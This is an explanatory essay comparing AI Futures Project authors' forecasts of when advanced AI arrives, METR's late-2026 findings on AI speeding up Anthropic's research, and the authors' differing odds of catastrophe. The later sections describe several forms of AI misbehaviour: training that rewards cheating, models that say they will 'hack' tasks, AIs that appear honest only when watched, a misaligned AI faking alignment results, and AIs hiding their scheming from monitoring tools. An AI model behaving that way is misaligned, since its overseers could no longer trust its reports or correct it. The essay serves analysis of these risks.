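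Lifland then adds time for what the model may have got wrong. The model assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms, but he suspects data will be a tighter constraint. He also allows for undiscovered mistakes. He did the same in 2025, and later judged his personal median for SC a better forecast than his model's median, which was earlier. Kokotajlo's intuition was that continued progress in coding agents would lead to AC in 2027 or perhaps 2028. Lifland's intuition was that it would take longer, and he called the disagreement a "pure vibes-level difference". No parameter in the model represents this difference, so better data on time horizons wouldn't necessarily resolve it.

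### Alexander's forecast

Alexander published his own numbers in June 2026, in the Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a lower bar than TED-AI. He gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause on AI research. He also estimated how long after AGI various later developments would come.

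| Development after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| The point of no return, after which humans couldn't plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

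He called AGI in 2031 his "modal scenario", with more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s. That date doesn't fit easily with his percentages. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, he gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within about eighteen months and another 25% chance of arriving in the seven years after that. The most likely single year would then be 2026 or 2027, unless he thought 2031 was much more likely than the years around it. He probably meant a typical scenario rather than the single most likely year.

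Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but he sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's for three reasons. He agrees more with Lifland's worldview when they talk. Kokotajlo's view also seems to him to need a multi-step argument for why a shortage of computing power won't slow algorithmic progress, and he doesn't fully understand that argument. This matters a great deal to his forecast because he expects the world to run into a compute bottleneck in about 2028. He also cites "cowardly Outside View reasons", meaning caution about straying too far from what other informed people think.

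He denied having changed his mind since *AI 2027* and pointed out that, at the launch, he had given later dates than the story's. But 2034 is at the far end of the range he gave then for himself and other members of the team, "later in the 2020s or early 2030s".

### The uplift calculation of August 2026

Nobody knows what time horizon an AC needs, as the dispute over one year or 125 showed, and this weakens forecasts based on time horizons. In August the AI Futures Project switched to a method it preferred, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the project extrapolates uplift minus 1, which it assumes grows exponentially.

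Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months from August 2026, so an AC would arrive in May 2028.

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Date for AC |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | May 2028 |
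| Each doubling takes 8 months | 4.2 | Mid-2029 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32, as in the full model | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |

The requirement for AC now hardly matters, as the authors intended. The uncertainty is now about today's uplift, for which the evidence is poor. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure in Anthropic's surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because one unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, had arrived ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo went up to 5, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

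The full model can also forecast AC from time horizons or from AI companies' revenue. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so the dates are less independent than they look. His final median for AC was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070.

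One reader said that the two forecasts hadn't drawn closer even though Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away, and that they were moving apart relative to the time remaining. Lifland replied that the ratio was a poor measure, since forecasts of one day and ten days would call for much the same actions. But he agreed that the situation was "somewhat concerning", because the gap in years had stayed about the same. A co-author wrote that it was "increasingly causing me angst" and that they should discuss it more among themselves.

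### METR's report on Anthropic

New evidence made both forecasts out of date within three months. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's internal index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

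The authors changed their minds because of an estimate based on those two numbers. Going from 1 to 1.9 is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), says this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, their most aggressive, had put the probability of a speedup that large by November 2026 at under 4%.

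Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times takes a much larger speedup in researchers' labour. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the report. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs, which AI's help with research doesn't enlarge, so to double overall progress, AI would have to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and that computing power stays on trend, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that labour must speed up ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put it at twelve.

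In the November update, all six authors expected SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The earliest forecast in August had been Kokotajlo's, which gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The six still disagreed about whether TED-AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2028, with probabilities ranging from 35% to 65%.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
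| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's research speedup per point of measured capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the least trust. The authors got it by keeping only the small share of simulations that were right about November. Those are the model's most extreme runs, and if only extreme runs match what happened, the model may have the wrong structure as well as the wrong inputs. The authors looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. The other methods are cruder, but all except the one based on staff estimates also point to 2027, and those are simple extrapolations that don't allow for AI speeding up research further.

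Alexander was not among the six, and his June figures predate the METR report. He mostly defers to the project's forecasts, so his timelines would presumably have moved earlier too.

### Objections to the November forecast

The estimate of 1.7 is uncertain. METR's figure for the acceleration falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and the same arithmetic gives an AI-driven speedup of about 1.3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including, according to Cotra, the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. FutureSearch's forecasters had raised the same worry about the original model in 2025.

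Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the authors had moved their timelines in the right direction but slightly too far. He put SAR in 2027 at a little under 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thought many of them were making an update they should have made months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration all along.

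The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but changed his mind on 22 November. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that Anthropic had probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments than the trend implied, because more productive researchers can make better use of it. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. In one of Greenblatt's models, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

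Tadepalli also found the staff's estimates unbelievable. He calculated that even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the newest models rather than go back to the older GPT-5.2. He converted this into a speedup of about 1.3. But GPT-5.2 was still useful, and the answers leave out whatever it already contributed, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the staff's estimates than it seems. The argument about experiment computing power is harder to dismiss, because it offers another cause for the same acceleration.

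His other main objection concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR measured how fast AI is automating AI research. People with long timelines often accept that this will happen but expect progress to stall in fields where data are hard to collect, and METR found no evidence for or against that. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, found moderate evidence that AI progress would keep accelerating after AI automates AI research, but that evidence concerns whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of computing power. An AI could do this and still lack the data to match top experts in other fields, so the case for SAR in 2027 is stronger than for TED-AI by the end of that year.

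## The authors' different odds of catastrophe

Kokotajlo's p(doom) is about 70% and Alexander's is about 20%, but they define doom differently. Alexander counts only outcomes in which humanity doesn't survive, while Kokotajlo seems to count every bad outcome, including a dictatorship that leaves people alive. Adding the other disasters Alexander worries about brings his total to about 44%.

### What each author has said

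Both men gave a figure in their April 2025 interview with Patel. Kokotajlo called his "sort of infamously high, like 70%". He didn't define doom, but he listed what has to go right to avoid it. The United States must not slow down so much that China takes the lead, or race so hard that it loses control of its AIs. The powerful people involved must also agree to share power, or the result is a "horrifying dictatorship or oligarchy". He gave that risk as one reason for his 70%, so he presumably counted dictatorship as doom.

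In a podcast interview later in 2025, the careers charity 80,000 Hours asked him how likely the world was to reach one of the good outcomes. He answered "Like 30% or so, 25%", which leaves 70% to 75% for the bad ones. He had earlier described a good future as one with abundance and strong rights for everyone, so survival alone wouldn't qualify. He also warned against taking the number very seriously, because he had no detailed model behind it.

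Alexander told Patel that his own figure was "more like 20%", the lowest on the team. He said it was "literally just p(doom) and not p(doom or oligarchy)", and that the 80% in which humanity survives includes many very bad outcomes.

If Alexander's figure was the lowest, Lifland's must have been above about 20% in April 2025. Lifland gave Filan no overall figure when they discussed alignment, and said he was "generally confused" about the chance that it would go well. He did give odds on a narrower question. If a misaligned AI took over, he thought it less than 50% likely to kill everyone. (He was speaking in early 2026, although the interview came out in August.)

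| Author and date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | About 70% | Doom, which he didn't define |
| Kokotajlo, later in 2025 | 25–30% | A good outcome |
| Alexander, April 2025 | About 20% | Humanity doesn't survive |
| Alexander, June 2026 | 20% | The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Under 50% | A misaligned AI that takes over kills all humans |

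Lifland's reason is that a powerful AI would need very few resources to keep people alive. It might care about them slightly, or spare them as part of an implicit bargain with aliens who care about them. But it might also see people as a small risk and kill them. Lifland thought many of his co-authors put the chance of extinction after a takeover close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Someone with such a view can expect an AI takeover and still have a fairly low p(doom), if doom means extinction. For example, with made-up odds of 60% for a takeover and 40% for extinction after one, the chance of extinction is 24%.

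### Alexander's narrow and broad figures

In June 2026 Alexander broke his estimate into parts on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs that people can no longer plausibly stop will want humanity gone, which is close to a probability of extinction. This assumes that companies keep putting their current effort into safety. If they did only as much as ordinary corporate incentives encourage, he would put the chance at 50%.

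He then considered what happens if those AIs don't eliminate humanity. In that case he gave an additional 30% chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential. The AIs might be partly misaligned, or they might serve a regime with abhorrent values. A nuclear war or a bioweapon might also cause a disaster before superintelligence arrives. The chance of one or the other is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44.

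Alexander doesn't give this total. If by "an additional 30%" he meant 30 percentage points, the total would be 50%. Either way, his broad figure is more than twice his narrow one. The narrow figure doesn't cover every route to extinction, because the 30% includes a bioweapon that kills everyone.

The broad figure is the better comparison with Kokotajlo's. Using it narrows the gap between the two men from 50 percentage points to about 26 to 31, so roughly half of their apparent disagreement comes from the definition of doom.

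Some of the remaining gap between their odds may also come from what each man counts as a catastrophe. Alexander thinks that even if someone used AI to seize power, things would probably go fine in most cases, because a dictator with limitless wealth and no rivals would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and most people aren't that sadistic. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he found it "terrifying" that a handful of people, or even one, might choose the values of the AIs that reshape the world. He might therefore count a comfortable dictatorship as a bad outcome when Alexander wouldn't.

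Alexander also gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to the people living in it, and a 20% chance that it will look like utopia to us as well. Kokotajlo's 25–30% for a good outcome falls between those numbers. The comparison is rough because "utopia" is a higher standard than "good", but Alexander is clearly less optimistic about the future than a p(doom) of 20% suggests.

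### Why a possible pause doesn't lower the 20%

Alexander thinks there is about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return. If a pause removed all the danger and his 20% p(doom) applied only to the other 60% of cases, his overall p(doom) would fall to 12%. He considered this calculation on Astral Codex Ten and rejected it.

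One reason is that a pause is most likely where the danger is already lower. If AI progresses slowly, or if an early disaster frightens people, governments are more likely to agree to a pause and researchers are more likely to solve alignment. The cases without a pause are therefore more dangerous than average. The other reason is that a pause might help alignment research a little but would mostly postpone the danger, perhaps for centuries, and delaying a catastrophe doesn't lower p(doom).

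He thinks his true estimate is a few points above 20% if there is no pause, and a few points below 20% once he accounts for the chance of one. He rounds both to 20% and admits that he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. A long pause would also be risky. For a 30-year pause, he guesses a 5% chance that humanity destroys itself with bioweapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through some kind of social decline.

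### Whether AI will help to solve alignment

Alexander's optimism about alignment depends on an AI that can solve the problem arriving before one that can take over. The first kind might not need to be smarter than the best human researchers, because a company could run millions of copies to do the equivalent of centuries of work.

He sees two ways this could fail. First, AI might learn to automate the economy long before it is any good at alignment, because alignment involves philosophical questions and companies mostly train AI on tasks with plenty of data and objective answers. Second, a misaligned AI might sabotage the research by pretending to try. Alexander thinks the second danger is smaller than it sounds. A misaligned AI would want its successor to share its goals, so it would have to do real alignment research while giving humans faked results. People might catch it with lie detectors,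 or by offering it a reward for the real research and threatening to deal with a rival AI instead.

In *AI 2027* the misaligned AI succeeds in passing on its goals. Filan asked Lifland why an AI should find alignment easy when humans find it so hard. Lifland agreed that some of the difficulty would carry over, but guessed that the AI would put in at least 1,000 times as much quality-adjusted research effort as humans. Alexander's hope also depends on abundant AI labour, but that labour is useful to humans only if the AIs doing the research are aligned or people can catch them cheating.

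Whether AIs will be aligned depends on how companies train them. As Alexander explained the scenario's argument to Patel, companies reward AI agents for finishing tasks quickly and successfully, and cheating often helps. A smaller part of the training teaches the agents not to lie or cheat. The resulting AI may resemble a startup founder who wants the company to succeed and follows regulations only to stay out of jail. As it gets smarter, it may conclude that success is its real goal and that it only needs to look honest while people are watching.

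Kokotajlo thinks this process has already begun. He told 80,000 Hours that current alignment techniques often fail to produce AIs that follow their developers' instructions, and that some models write in their reasoning that they will "hack" a problem they can't solve properly. He thought it was good news that the cheating appeared earlier than the scenario had predicted, because that leaves more time to work on it. He also found an AI that cares only about scoring well in training less frightening than one with long-term plans.

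Alexander is less sure which part of the training will have the stronger effect. Language models have turned out friendlier than he once feared, and they seem to understand human values well. He also cites research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it worse in many others. He finds this hopeful because training a model to be good in some ways might likewise make it good in general.

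The two men describe a very similar danger in the tools researchers are developing to read an AI's thoughts. Kokotajlo worries that if a company punishes an AI whenever such a tool detects deception, the AI may learn to deceive in ways the tool can't detect. In the future Alexander considers most likely, companies do exactly this. Sometimes it works, and sometimes the AIs get better at hiding their scheming. The tools eventually succeed, partly because good things turn out to be correlated "in a very lucky way". He says it's easy to imagine a variation in which they fail.

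### How many things have to go right

Kokotajlo and Alexander also combine the risks differently. Kokotajlo told Patel that "a bunch of stuff has to go right". Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he can think of many ways for humanity to win, and that misalignment would persist only if all of them failed.

This difference can matter more than any single estimate. Suppose there are three safeguards, each with an independent 50% chance of working. Humanity's chance of success is 12.5% if it needs all three to work, but 87.5% if any one is enough. Real safeguards aren't independent, and neither man used this calculation, but it shows how two people could agree about each safeguard and still have very different p(doom)s.

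Kokotajlo's view is easier to understand given how many separate problems he sees. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that his main concern is loss of control over AI, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, job losses and bioterrorism. Solving alignment would resolve the first but could make the second worse, because a chief executive with an army of perfectly obedient superintelligences might be able to take over the country. He told 80,000 Hours that dictators have always needed people to fill their armies and run their factories, but whoever controls the AIs won't need anyone.

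Alexander takes this risk seriously when a government is involved, but he can't make the corporate version "hang together". The chief executive would need help from people on the alignment team and from security staff whose job is to notice unauthorised changes to the AI's values. He compares it to a hospital boss persuading doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors, and thinks such conspiracies are rare and difficult.

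They differ about the companies too. Kokotajlo used to hope that a responsible company would get ahead and then use its lead to work on safety. By April 2025 he no longer expected this, he told Patel, because many people at the companies thought they could fix any problems as they went along. He didn't have much faith in the government either, since it lacks the expertise. He was more hopeful in August 2026, after about 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition for governments to be able to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. He called this "really encouraging", but didn't say how much it changed his odds.

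Neither man has much evidence for his figure. Alexander admits that he may be optimistic because he doesn't understand alignment techniques well enough to see their flaws. Most alignment specialists are more pessimistic than he is, while most other AI experts and the general public are less pessimistic, and he gives the two groups about equal weight. Lifland told Filan that the team probably made the scenario's AIs misaligned because that was its median view when it started. He has since tried a simple model in which the chance of success depends on how much computing power a company spends on alignment and how good its leaders' decisions are. He doubts that a more complicated version would help much until someone can estimate which goals a given kind of training produces. Forecasts of AI timelines start from measurements, such as METR's time horizons, but the authors have nothing similar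 for alignment.

### Whether timelines explain the gap

Kokotajlo has a higher p(doom) than Alexander, and his shorter timelines can account for only part of the difference. If superintelligence comes sooner, researchers have less time to solve alignment and governments have less time to react.

Suppose that doom is 70% likely if superintelligence arrives before 2030 and 40% likely if it arrives later. These odds are invented, and neither man has given any like them. Someone who thinks an early arrival is 60% likely would have a p(doom) of 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%. Someone who thinks it is 30% likely would have a p(doom) of 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%. Halving the chance of an early arrival lowers the total by only nine points. Even someone certain of a later arrival would have a p(doom) of 40%, twice Alexander's figure. Timelines alone could explain a fall from 70% to 20% only if a later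 arrival were far safer than an early one.

Lifland's position also counts against the explanation. Alexander prefers Lifland's timelines to Kokotajlo's, but if Alexander had the lowest p(doom) on the team in April 2025, Lifland's must have been higher. Alexander's figure was the same in June 2026.

Kokotajlo does want superintelligence to come later. He recommended to Lawfare that the United States and China delay it deliberately, let each other inspect how they train their AIs, and share their research. This is different from superintelligence taking longer to build. A later arrival could be more dangerous in one respect, because the world will have more computing power by then. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast. If an agreement collapsed after years of building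 data centres, the race to superintelligence could be much quicker than it would be today. His plan therefore includes destroying the new data centres if the agreement collapses.

All of these doom figures predate the November 2026 update, in which the project's authors moved their timelines much earlier. With the invented odds above, raising the chance of an early arrival from 60% to 90% would increase p(doom) from 58% to 67%.
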